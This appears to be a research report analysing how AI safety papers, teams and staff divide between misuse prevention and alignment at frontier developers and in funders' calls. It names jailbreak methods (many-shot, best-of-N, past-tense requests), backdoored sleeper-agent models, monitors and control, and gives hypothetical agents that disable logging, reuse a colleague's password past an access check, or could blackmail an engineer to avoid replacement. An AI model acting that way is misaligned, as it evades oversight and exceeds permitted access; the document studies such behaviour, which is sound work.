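Before language models dominated the field, much of the AI safety literature addressed neither misuse nor alignment. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two academic indexes in November 2023 for AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers connected to 11 influential works. They screened about 2,800 candidates and kept 383, most of them peer-reviewed. The most common of their eight risk types was noise and outliers, where a system fails on corrupted or unusual data without anyone attacking it. Adversarial attacks ranked sixth. The least common was "undesirable behaviour", the type closest to misalignment. Its most cited examples are theoretical papers on whether an agent would accept correction or rewrite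 its own code.

Their search would have found much of the image research that the tracker seems to have put under reliability. A division of all robustness research, including work on cameras and medical scans, would need a third category for accidents, which might well be the largest.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked only at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They collected papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked there, and that could help to make AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. This produced 80 papers, and each went into its single best category:

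| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Control | 0 |

Robustness had ten papers and model organisms had one. But Delaney and colleagues defined robustness to include work against human attackers, work against attacks from other AI systems, and work on models that behave in unintended ways in unfamiliar situations, so the ten papers could serve either misuse prevention or alignment. Categories with no papers are easier to interpret, though the counts depend on the search. DeepMind had published on interactions between AI systems, but those papers fell outside the search.

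When Delaney and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one paper explicitly presented as control work, and it was by outside researchers. They expected companies to take an interest if outsiders could show that control was promising. By April 2025 Google DeepMind's safety plan treated the model as an untrusted employee, the central idea of control, and later that year Anthropic published its sabotage risk report. Arb Research lists 22 papers and posts on control for the year to November 2025 and names all three companies among those working on it.

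Research close to model organisms has also grown. Arb Research lists 17 items on emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. Researchers can use such models for much the same purpose as a sleeper agent. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to keep finding model organisms unattractive, partly because publicity about deliberately misaligned models might backfire.

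### A survey that excludes misuse

Arb Research's survey complements the tracker by approaching the field from the opposite side. It covers a single year, counts blog posts as well as papers, and excludes misuse by definition. According to its *Methodology*, the team gathered every preprint with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers, and posts from two forums where alignment researchers write, among other sources. Language models did a first sort and people made the final choices. This search could easily miss a new jailbreak defence by academics who never use the phrase "AI safety".

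Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety still includes some misuse work. Its entry *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) includes monitoring for misuse in its explanation of how the work should help. The largest entry in its *Evals* (2025), red-teaming, has 57 papers and covers attacks on current models to see what they do or to test a theory. That description could equally describe a jailbreak or a test for deception.

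The two counts look very different side by side:

| Topic | Tracker: three conferences, 2019–2026 | Arb Research: year to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 286 | 57 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 6 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 17 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 29 |
| Control | 9 | 22 |

The 17 monitoring items concern only models' written reasoning, and Arb Research says their purpose is to catch misalignment, scheming or deception. The 29 items combine separate entries for deception (13), sandbagging (9), where a model hides what it can do, and scheming (7).

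With safeguards as misuse, red-teaming as dual-purpose and the other three topics as alignment, the misuse share of Arb Research's 131 items is between 5% and 48%. The tracker's range was 23% to 95%. The two overlap, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but anyone who read only one of them would get a very different impression of the field. (Arb Research lets an item appear under more than one heading, so the 131 may include repeats.)

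Arb Research's figure for misuse is low mostly because of its own scope, so citing it as evidence that safety researchers neglect misuse would be circular. Its figure for control is more informative. Arb Research found more than twice as many items on control in one year as the tracker found at three conferences in nearly eight years. Control researchers evidently publish much of their work elsewhere, so the tracker understates this kind of alignment work. Arb Research also estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, whereas the number of safety papers in the tracker doubled between 2024 and 2025. The difference may be partly because many new authors have no link to a known safety organisation, which made Arb Research's search less likely to find them.

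### Why papers are a poor measure of effort

Papers can represent very different amounts of work, but each adds one to the count. Among the safeguards papers that Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists, the one on Anthropic's original jailbreak classifiers has 43 authors and a title that mentions thousands of hours of red-teaming, while one on a content filter called OmniGuard has seven authors. Paper counts also don't track Arb Research's staffing estimates, which are over 100 full-time equivalents for the six papers on safeguards and between 5 and 50 for the 22 items on control.

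Delaney and colleagues suggest that robustness research is especially likely to stay unpublished, because explaining how a defence works could help attackers get around it. A company loses less by publishing interpretability research. If they are right, published papers underrepresent the work against misuse done by the companies with the most to protect. They consider this likely because of companies' incentives, but do not estimate how much research is missing.

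Other work is public but in a format that these counts exclude. Developers describe many of their tests in system cards, the documents they release alongside new models, and a single card may cover both jailbreak tests and tests for deception. Delaney and colleagues excluded anything that a company had not shared as a paper. The tracker is stricter and leaves out workshop papers, preprints that no conference accepted, company reports and blog posts. A count of conference papers would miss Anthropic's sabotage risk report, for example, which is substantial alignment work.

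Secrecy probably hides more misuse work than alignment work, while the preference for preprints and forum posts has the opposite effect. Without figures for either effect, there is no good way to correct the tracker's result, or even to tell which way a correction should go.

### Weak evaluations of jailbreaks

The number of papers is also a poor measure of how much researchers have learned. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that research on keeping language models aligned under attack risks "treading water". They base this concern on image research, where later studies broke more than 50 published defences, often with attacks that were already available when the defences came out.

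The problem is easiest to see from what a robustness test tries to measure. Let f be the model, x an ordinary input, C(x) the set of altered inputs that an attacker may use, and d a measure of how far the answer moves. The quantity of interest is the worst case:

δ*(x) = max over x̃ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x̃))

Calculating the worst case exactly is infeasible for most practical systems, so researchers look for a lower and an upper bound. An attack finds one bad input, which shows that the worst case is at least that bad. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed change can move the answer further than some limit. Certificates are extremely hard to obtain for language models, which leaves only the lower bound from attacks. A weak attack gives a low bound, which makes a poor defence look good.

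Schwinn and colleagues had reason to think the attacks were weak. Automated methods usually succeeded well under 100% of the time even against undefended models, and skilled people did better. One team reached nearly 100% by combining human-designed prompts with automated search. Researchers also found that putting a harmful request in the past tense could jailbreak most leading models, a weakness the automated attacks had missed.

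Deciding whether an attack has worked is another source of error. Many studies use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and Schwinn and colleagues cite evidence that such judges are often only slightly better than random guessing. When the judge is a commercial model, its developer may change it between two studies. Some benchmarks also count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some models do this for anyone who asks. A low score might then reflect what the developer chose to forbid rather than how well the model resists attack.

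Commercial models are also harder to study because outsiders cannot see what developers change. In 2023, researchers showed that attacks designed on open models also worked on commercial ones. Some developers then updated their systems and the attacks stopped working, but outsiders could not tell whether the models had become more robust or the developers had added a filter for those particular attacks. Schwinn and colleagues doubt that independent teams will correct the literature as they did in image research, because testing large models costs much more and brings little reward. Rando and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions.

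None of this changes how much time researchers spent, so the tracker's count of 783 papers on adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards might be a fair measure of where effort went, but a poor one of how much safer models became. Discounting only the jailbreak papers would also be unfair, because Schwinn and colleagues did not examine research on scheming or control, where success may be just as difficult to define.

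Their remedy is to study smaller problems with clear answers. For example, a developer could train a model to keep a secret key unless it receives a specific hidden input, and researchers could compete to extract the key. Success could be checked without a judge, and everyone would know in advance that a working attack existed. They discuss the objection that real attackers face whole systems with input filters, output filters and account monitoring, so a defence that works on the smaller problem may fail in practice. They also concede that defenders of language models have an opportunity that image research mostly lacked, because filters can screen requests and answers based on their meaning. Such filters had already produced strong results against harmful requests.

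## How do frontier developers divide the work among teams?

Staff time is a more direct measure of effort than published papers, and frontier developers group their safety staff into named teams. Some team names clearly match either preventing misuse or securing alignment, but many don't, and the companies have reorganized their teams several times since 2023.

### Anthropic

In 2025, after releasing its first jailbreak classifiers, Anthropic set up a Safeguards Research Team to work on jailbreak robustness, automated red-teaming and monitoring, "both for model misuse and misalignment". It named ten members, including the leader, Mrinank Sharma. An unofficial summary, *Introducing Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team*, lists some of the attacks the team wanted to understand. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests.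 In best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker tries random variations of one request until one works. Both attacks need a hostile user, so the attacker rule would put much of this work under misuse. But the team also hoped that working close to deployed products would help it spot early signs of misalignment.

The ten researchers worked alongside a larger organisation called Safeguards, which builds deployment infrastructure, puts safety mechanisms into products and maintains the policies for users.

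Anthropic's job advertisement from the same year, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Robustness*, was for a Robustness Team with almost the same remit. Anthropic placed this team inside both Alignment Science, one of its research groups, and the safeguards organisation. The two team names may well refer to much the same people. Either way, someone counting staff by department could list these researchers under alignment or under misuse, or count them twice.

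The advertisement covers both misuse and alignment. Four of the five papers it recommends to applicants are about jailbreaks, and Arb Research classifies the fifth as control research. The sample projects lean more towards alignment. A new hire might train language models to subvert Anthropic's safety techniques and measure how well they succeed, or run experiments on AI debate, where models argue opposing sides to help a judge reach the right answer. Another sample project is to build tools for evaluating jailbreaks written by language models.

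Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team has a clearer purpose. Its leader, Evan Hubinger, described two jobs in a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. The first comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk. When Anthropic evaluates a new model, staff write a report on its capabilities and, if those require safeguards, a second report on the safeguards. Hubinger's team looks for flaws in both reports before the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make their decision. A safeguards report could easily concern jailbreak classifiers, so this job serves both misuse prevention and alignment.

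The second job is research on model organisms, which are models deliberately built to be misaligned, including the sleeper agent described earlier. Hubinger gave two reasons for building them. If researchers learn to write convincing safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), they can test those arguments on the models. If they never learn to, the models provide concrete evidence of danger, which Anthropic would need to persuade others that a pause was worthwhile.

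Anthropic says its Frontier Red Team stress-tests AI systems to learn the full extent of their capabilities and anticipate what comes next. The results help Anthropic decide which safeguards against misuse a model needs. They also matter for alignment, since the damage a misaligned model could do depends on its abilities. Anyone dividing the team's time between misuse prevention and alignment would therefore have to look at individual projects.

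Sharma, then Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research, left in February 2026 (The Decoder, *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*). He wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026). In June, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) identified Dave Orr as Head of Safeguards and Logan Graham as leader of the Frontier Red Team, while passing on a report that both were about to meet the US Commerce Department. The government had just suspended foreign access to two Claude models over a suspected jailbreak, and Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone to comply.

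By November 2026, Anthropic's alignment page described two branches of work, one that develops training methods and another that tests models and manages the risk of unexpected behaviour. The second branch includes "the safety structures we build around them", so Anthropic's alignment staff do some of the work that the change rule would count under misuse. The page also lists the company's other research teams, including the Frontier Red Team, Interpretability and Societal Impacts, but no Safeguards research team. This omission is only weak evidence that the team has closed, because its members could be working in Alignment or the Safeguards organisation.

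Even when the structure is clear, people work across teams. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety includes Graham, Jan Leike, Samuel Bowman and Ethan Perez in its author list for the original jailbreak classifier paper. Arb Research names the last three as the leaders of Anthropic's teams for scalable alignment, alignment evaluations and control. Those three may have contributed little to the paper, but a count based on team membership would record all of their time as alignment work.

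### OpenAI

OpenAI once had a prominent team devoted entirely to alignment, called Superalignment, which it created in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than all of humanity combined. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, OpenAI earmarked roughly 20% of its computing power for the project. Developers rarely put a number on their commitment to a single aim. However, this figure was a promise, and OpenAI has not published how much compute the team actually used.

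OpenAI's Superalignment team broke up in May 2024. Leike, its co-leader, resigned and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April, told Fortune (2024) that August that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) and that only about 16 remained. These are one former employee's estimates and may include people outside Superalignment, but OpenAI has published no comparable figures.

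In September 2024 OpenAI formed a Mission Alignment group under Joshua Achiam. Arb Research did not regard it as a replacement for Superalignment, and reported at the end of 2025 that Superalignment had no named successor and that OpenAI had no public alignment agenda. By then OpenAI had an Alignment team and a larger Safety Systems group. Safety Systems had teams for robustness, interpretability, safety oversight, pretraining safety, safety research and trustworthy AI, and OpenAI planned to add one for misalignment research. Preparedness and Model Policy were listed separately.

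OpenAI's Safety Systems team serves more than one aim. Johannes Heidecke ran it from 2024 until July 2026, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, describes his work as covering model alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities. The Robustness team's aim is also hard to tell from its name. OpenAI's robustness research in 2025 included a paper on making a model more resistant to attacks by letting it use more compute while it answers. That would help against a malicious user, and perhaps in other situations that push a model towards bad behaviour.

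OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for assessing whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. It covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. The weapons and cyberattack risks are largely misuse problems, although a misaligned model could also attack computers. Self-improvement is closer to alignment, because the main fear is that people would lose control of the process.

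OpenAI reorganised these teams in the summer of 2026. In July its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese as vice president of research and safety. He said the demands on safety were rising as the company trained models faster and released them more often. Glaese had previously been vice president of research and head of alignment, according to WIRED. Heidecke left, and Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems, reporting to Glaese. Stan points out that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

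The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and divided its subjects among senior staff in existing teams. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the company now called head of safety. Constantin notes that the allocation of subjects to senior staff is not in dispute.

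Reporting lines matter more than the name when counting effort by aim. The people responsible for risks from weapons, hacking and self-improvement all report to Jain, and the safety teams as a whole report to Glaese, a former head of alignment. This structure doesn't separate misuse work from alignment work above the level of individual teams or projects.

Lists of names from 2025 are also out of date. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Achiam has left, as has Sandhini Agarwal, who led safety teams. Techyes reports that Andrea Vallone, who built OpenAI's Model Policy research team, joined Anthropic's alignment team under Leike. At OpenAI she worked on how to deploy new models and on training with rule-based rewards. If she does similar work at Anthropic, a count of staff by department would show a gain for alignment even though the research had hardly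 changed.

### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind had the clearest division in 2025. Arb Research lists a Mitigations team, which handled refusal training, jailbreak robustness and account bans, and a Loss of Control team, which handled control research and tests of models' alignment. This split closely matches the two sets of defences, against misuse and against misalignment, that Shah and colleagues set out that year.

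Other DeepMind teams did work relevant to both misuse and misalignment. Frontier Safety Risk Assessment was responsible for evaluations, threat models and the company's safety framework. Interpretability could also serve either aim, as could the consistency training that Irpan, Turner and colleagues developed. Even Mitigations would fall partly under alignment by the change rule, because it handled refusal training.

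Google has since moved some of its safety staff. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as the division's senior vice president in August 2026. Later that month, news emerged that Google would transfer an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) mentions worries inside the company that the team would lose independence and become less able to identify risks in new models.

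Google has moved a team of 90 people who assess the risks of its Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, out of DeepMind, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026). Part of the work on misuse is therefore now done outside DeepMind. It is unclear how much this team overlaps with Frontier Safety Risk Assessment or Mitigations, so the neat division of 2025 may no longer hold.

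xAI's safety teams in 2025 were Applied Safety and Model Evaluation. Arb Research describes them as "nominally" focused on misuse and lists no alignment team at xAI. Meta described safety as "integrated into" its capabilities research, and also had an alignment group in FAIR, its older research laboratory. If safety work is spread throughout Meta's capabilities research, outsiders have no good way to count the people doing it.

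The table below sorts teams by their names and known responsibilities. It covers the main teams that Arb Research listed at the end of 2025, but leaves out several that have little to do with robustness, such as Anthropic's Model Welfare team.

| Developer | Mainly misuse | Mainly alignment | Both, or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust and Safety | Scalable Alignment, Alignment Evals, Alignment Stress-Testing, Alignment Mitigations, Control | Safeguards, Frontier Red Team, Interpretability |
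| OpenAI | None | Alignment, Misalignment Research (planned) | Robustness, Safety Oversight, Safety Research, Preparedness, Model Policy |
| Google DeepMind | Mitigations | Loss of Control, Amplified Oversight | Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, Interpretability |
| xAI | Applied Safety, Model Evaluation | None | None |
| Meta | None | FAIR Alignment | Safety work within capabilities research |

Anthropic has five teams in the alignment column and one, Safeguards, in the misuse column. These counts don't measure team size, and Safeguards could employ more people than all five alignment teams combined.

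### How many people work on each aim

The most detailed public staffing estimates are Arb Research's for 2025. They cover the whole field, so the estimate for control includes people at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, and at the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Line of work | Estimated FTEs | Most likely aim |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 100+ | Misuse |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 10–100 | Alignment |
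| Control | 5–50 | Alignment |
| Unlearning | 10–50 | Either |
| Data-poisoning defence | 5–20 | Either |

Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

Despite these wide ranges, safeguards had at least twice as many FTEs as control, even if control had 50. If control had only five, the ratio was at least 20:1. The ratio has no upper limit, because "100+" could mean 110 or 400. The comparison is much weaker if chain-of-thought monitoring is counted with control on the alignment side, since together they had between 15 and 150 FTEs. If safeguards had exactly 100, the ratio of safeguards to this combined group could be anywhere from 2:3 to almost 7:1.

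Taking the middle of each range does not help much, because the ratio depends on which kind of midpoint is used. The ordinary midpoint for control is 27.5, which makes safeguards about 3.6 times as large. But a range like 5–50 looks like an order-of-magnitude guess, for which the geometric midpoint, the square root of 5 × 50, is arguably more natural. That midpoint is about 16, which raises the ratio to 6.3.

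The bounds used earlier for papers also work for staff. Suppose that all the safeguards staff work on misuse, that everyone in control and chain-of-thought monitoring works on alignment, and that the other two lines of work are dual-purpose. The misuse share is lowest when safeguards has 100 FTEs, the other four lines are at the top of their ranges and all the dual-purpose work serves alignment:

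100 / (100 + 150 + 70) = 31%

It is highest when the alignment work is at the bottom of its range, the dual-purpose work is at the top, and all of that work serves to prevent misuse:

(100 + 70) / (100 + 15 + 70) = 92%

A larger safeguards figure would raise the upper bound toward 100%. If some of the safeguards staff were building monitors for misaligned models, the lower bound would fall.

This calculation is unreliable because it adds the estimates together, and some people probably appear in more than one line. The five low figures add up to 130, and the five high figures to 320 if the safeguards figure stays at 100. Arb Research names Ilia Shumailov under both safeguards and data-poisoning defence, and lists one paper, on whether models can disguise their reasoning, under both control and chain-of-thought monitoring. Unless the estimators split such a person's time between the two lines,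 as an FTE count should, the totals include that person twice. The estimators also relied on public information, spent only about two hours on each entry, and say they are not specialists in most of the subjects.

The split depends even more on which lines are counted. Arb Research puts "iterative alignment", the routine training that companies use to make models behave as intended, at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". Adding 500 people to the alignment side would reduce the lower bound on the misuse share from 31% to 12%. This work is as hard to classify as the papers on alignment training, and nobody has published a figure for how much of it is refusal training.

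### A second estimate of the field

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) counted technical AI safety staff by organisation instead of by subject. He used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites to estimate how many such staff each had. He arrived at about 600 full-time equivalents at 67 active organisations and estimated that the total was growing by 21% a year.

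| Developer | Technical safety FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 |
| OpenAI | 15 |
| Meta | 5 |

The four companies together had 90 FTEs, or 15% of the total. The UK's AI Security Institute had 50, more than any one of the companies. xAI does not appear in the list.

These numbers cannot be split between misuse and alignment, because each organisation is listed under a single category. All 40 people counted at Anthropic are listed under interpretability, although Anthropic had many other safety teams. McAleese told a reader that the count included work on both misalignment and misuse, and mentioned jailbreaks and robustness among the topics.

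The company figures are probably too low. Arb Research estimated that more than 100 FTEs work on safeguards alone and said that most of the big laboratories pay for this work. If most of those people work at the laboratories, they roughly equal or outnumber the 90 people McAleese counted for all technical safety work at four companies. Google's responsibility team alone had about 90 people in 2026, though some of them may not do technical research. Readers said that the counts for other organisations were also too low. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, put its technical safety staff at about 18, while the table lists 10. The same reader argued that the method misses many academics who work on safety outside organisations labelled as safety organisations, and McAleese agreed.

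The 100 probably includes many company engineers who are missing from the 600, so dividing 100 by 600 doesn't give the share of the field that works on safeguards.

Arb Research also gives upper bounds on the share of each company's workforce that works on safety. The highest is 5%, apparently for Anthropic, and the lowest is 1%, apparently for xAI. These figures cover safety as a whole, and the true shares could be far lower.

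### Research staff and operations staff

Much of the disagreement between these estimates probably comes from differences in who they count as safety staff. A researcher might invent a better way to detect jailbreaks. An engineer then has to make the detector run on every conversation, and someone has to write the rules for what it flags and decide what to do about the accounts it catches. Anthropic's Safeguards organisation does the operational work, while its Safeguards Research Team was set up to do the research. At DeepMind, Mitigations handled both account bans, which are operational work, and jailbreak robustness, which is largely research.

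Preventing misuse needs many operations staff because new users and new attackers arrive every day. Alignment currently needs fewer, although that could change as companies monitor more of what their own AI agents do. If a company employs 20 researchers on misuse, 20 on alignment, and 60 people who enforce the rules for users, misuse accounts for 50% of its researchers but 80% of its safety staff. Someone could correctly quote either figure as the company's "misuse share".

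The first figure is better for a question about robustness research, but it is harder to obtain because job titles and team names rarely separate the two kinds of work. Anthropic, for example, advertised for someone to join its Robustness Team who could call themselves both a scientist and an engineer.

Some of the work is done outside the companies. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, quoted by Willison, Anthropic says it runs no evaluations of nuclear and radiological risk itself and relies on a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Counts of Anthropic's staff don't include the agency's specialists or outside red-teamers. The same card covers around 600 prompt-injection scenarios, tests of biological knowledge, and staged situations in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Preventing misuse and securing alignment clearly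 both took a good deal of time, but the results alone cannot show how much.

### What companies do not publish

None of these developers publishes how it divides its safety staff, budget or compute between preventing misuse and securing alignment. The available totals cover whole companies. Anthropic filed its prospectus for a stock market listing in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. His ten main points from the filing include cash, profit and control of the company, but no safety budget. DeepMind spent £1.3 billion in 2024, according to Arb Research, but that figure excludes most of the real cost, such as the compute for Gemini.

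Anthropic offered between $315,000 and $560,000 a year for the Robustness Team post. At those rates, 100 researchers would cost between $31.5 million and $56 million a year before shares, benefits or compute. Multiplying this salary range by the FTE estimates would give only a very loose idea of how spending divides, because the range is for one job at one company and operations staff may earn quite different amounts.

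Compute would be hard to divide between misuse and alignment even if the companies released their accounts. A classifier that screens every conversation for misuse uses more compute as the product gains users, even if nobody is doing research on it, whereas an alignment experiment uses compute only while researchers run it. Misuse could appear to take most of the safety budget if a company recorded this screening as safety spending, and a smaller share if it recorded the screening as an ordinary cost of serving customers. OpenAI's 20% pledge avoided this problem because it reserved compute for a single research programme. No frontier developer is known to have made a similar pledge for misuse.

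## What did Open Philanthropy's 2025 call ask robustness researchers to do?

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, issued a request for proposals (RFP), a public call describing the research it hoped to fund. It planned to spend roughly $40 million on technical AI safety research over five months, and more if the applications were good enough (*Request for Proposals*, 2025). Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million, and researchers could start with a 300-word expression of interest.

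The call listed 21 research areas in five groups. Open Philanthropy starred its eight favourites and marked three others with a dagger to indicate a high bar. Four of the stars went to adversarial machine learning, a group of five areas in which a blue team tries to make an AI system follow a safety rule very reliably and a red team attacks it. The starred areas in this group were jailbreaks, backdoors, alternatives to adversarial training, and control evaluations, which test whether safety measures would hold up against AI systems that were trying to sabotage their developers. The fifth area, unlearning, had no star.

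Open Philanthropy gave misalignment as its reason for the whole call. It worried that agents near human level might accidentally develop goals that conflicted with their developers', and that superhuman systems might outgrow today's safety techniques. Under the purpose rule, a coder could count all $40 million as alignment money. But applicants had to meet the criteria for particular areas, and some of those criteria were broad enough to include much work on misuse.

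### Harm that nobody requested

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to all 21 research areas, separately describes two lines of research within the jailbreak area. In the first, researchers write inputs that make an AI agent pursue a user's harmful goal despite its developer's efforts to prevent this. The second concerns cases where a model does harm without being told to, on an input that somebody could have typed innocently. Open Philanthropy wanted both because they reveal how well developers can instil rules in a model. It cared more about the second, explaining that it was "more interested in safety" than in security. By safety it meant violations that arise when nobody is trying to cause them, which is close to how Lin and colleagues use the word.

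That was only a preference, but the model's bad behaviour had to be competent and goal-directed. An agent that deletes a customer database because it misread a file name has made a mistake, and Open Philanthropy expected such mistakes to become rarer as models became more capable. If the agent instead switches off a logging tool, and does so again by another route after an engineer turns it back on, its actions seem to serve a goal. Open Philanthropy admitted that there is no clear line between mistakes and goal-directed behaviour. It looked for actions that serve one goal at several points in time, or across variations of the same situation. Most jailbreak research requires much less, and counts an attack as successful if the model gives a single answer that it should have refused.

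Open Philanthropy also preferred research on agents over chatbots, and on behaviour the developer had clearly forbidden over borderline cases. It was more interested in rules that developers train into a model than in rules they write into the prompt. Much prompt injection research fits this last preference poorly, because it typically studies rules in the prompt.

An "unintentional" input needs a definition, and Open Philanthropy invited applicants to work on one. They could start from records of real use and remove everything adversarial. Or they could require low perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a language model. For a text x of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

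PPL(x) = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The strings of near-random characters that some automated attacks produce have high perplexity, and an engineer's ordinary request has low perplexity. But the novel-writing pretext in the pathogen case is fluent English, so it would score low as well. A perplexity limit would remove strange inputs and leave many hostile ones.

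### Rewriting a jailbreak proposal

A team would have to change nearly every part of its plan to suit Open Philanthropy's 2025 call if it wanted to search for strings of characters that make a chatbot explain how to grow a pathogen, counted an attack as successful whenever the chatbot did not refuse, and hoped to fix the problem by filtering the answers.

| Part of the proposal | First version | Revised version | Status in the call |
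|---|---|---|---|
| System | Chatbot | Agent that runs a laboratory's computers | Preferred |
| Measure of success | One answer without a refusal | A forbidden goal pursued over several steps and in several versions of the task | Required |
| Input | Strings built to break the model | Ordinary requests from honest staff | Preferred |
| Remedy | Filter on the answers | Training that changes the agent itself | Required in the area on alternatives to adversarial training |

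In the revised version, a scientist might ask the agent to finish an analysis by Friday. An access check would delay the work, so the agent uses a colleague's password, though nobody asked it to break in. When the researchers block that route, the agent finds another.

The team could have met the competence requirement while keeping the malicious user, by moving to an agent that carries out a harmful task over many steps. One of the guide's example projects is to build more realistic tasks like those in AgentHarm, a set of harmful jobs that a user asks an agent to do. Open Philanthropy had heard that models are easier to jailbreak when a task looks fake, for instance because it mentions "John Doe". So misuse research was eligible in the jailbreak area, but at a disadvantage. Under the attacker rule, the project moves from misuse to alignment only when the team replaces the hostile inputs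 with honest ones. That change also drops the team's original question of whether the model helps people grow pathogens.

### Backdoors, filters and removed facts

Open Philanthropy treated backdoored models, such as the sleeper agent, as test cases. It compared them to a "challenge trial", in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The attacker in these projects must have full access to the model's weights, so the defender cannot prevent the backdoor. Open Philanthropy thought this setup suited both natural misalignment and poisoning by outsiders. Attackers with less control, such as people who can only alter the ratings used in training, had lower priority or might be out of scope. The experiment by Souly and colleagues would presumably have ranked low on this criterion because its attacker controls only a few hundred training documents, although that is closer to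 what a real outsider could do.

Open Philanthropy's other preferences for backdoor research fit the threat of a misaligned model better than that of a saboteur. It preferred changes in the model's situation over secret phrases as triggers. It also suggested checking a worrying result from Hubinger and colleagues, who found that adversarial training failed to remove their backdoors and sometimes made them worse.

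The research area on alternatives to adversarial training had the strictest rule about method. Eligible work had to improve the worst behaviour of a single model without putting filters or monitors around it, so Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers would not have qualified. Open Philanthropy saw some value in monitors and hoped to fund them through control evaluations, but it thought relying heavily on them was risky because a human attacker, or the model itself, might learn to evade them.

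This is practically a funder applying the change rule from earlier, and it gives little indication of who causes the harm. One example project is a model that never helps users make bombs, which clearly falls under misuse by the attacker rule.

Another example concerns latent adversarial training, the method that Sheshadri and colleagues used. Researchers look for a small shift in the model's internal activations that produces bad behaviour, then train the model to behave well despite the shift. If δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the sizes of the shift in different directions, the usual search stays inside a ball:

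δ₁² + δ₂² + … ≤ ε²

Some points in this ball correspond to no input that anyone could type, while some dangerous inputs may lie outside it. Open Philanthropy suggested stretching the ball to match real activations:

(δ₁/σ₁)² + (δ₂/σ₂)² + … ≤ ε²

Here σᵢ is how widely activations from real inputs spread in direction i, so the search goes further in directions where those activations vary more. A better search of this kind could help against a malicious user or a misaligned model.

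Open Philanthropy gave one motive for unlearning under each aim. Removing knowledge of virology would help prevent misuse for bioweapons, and removing knowledge of how AI companies monitor their models would help secure alignment. Applicants had to use a strict test. Suppose a developer removes 1,000 facts from a model. A red team with access to the weights retrains the model on 800 of them, then asks about the other 200. If the model answers correctly, and nobody could have worked out those answers from the 800, the facts were still in the weights. Existing methods failed this test badly. Open Philanthropy chose it partly because models could be stolen. The test is arguably stricter than necessary for removing knowledge of monitoring, because a deployed model usually has no chance to retrain itself.

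### Awards and their aims

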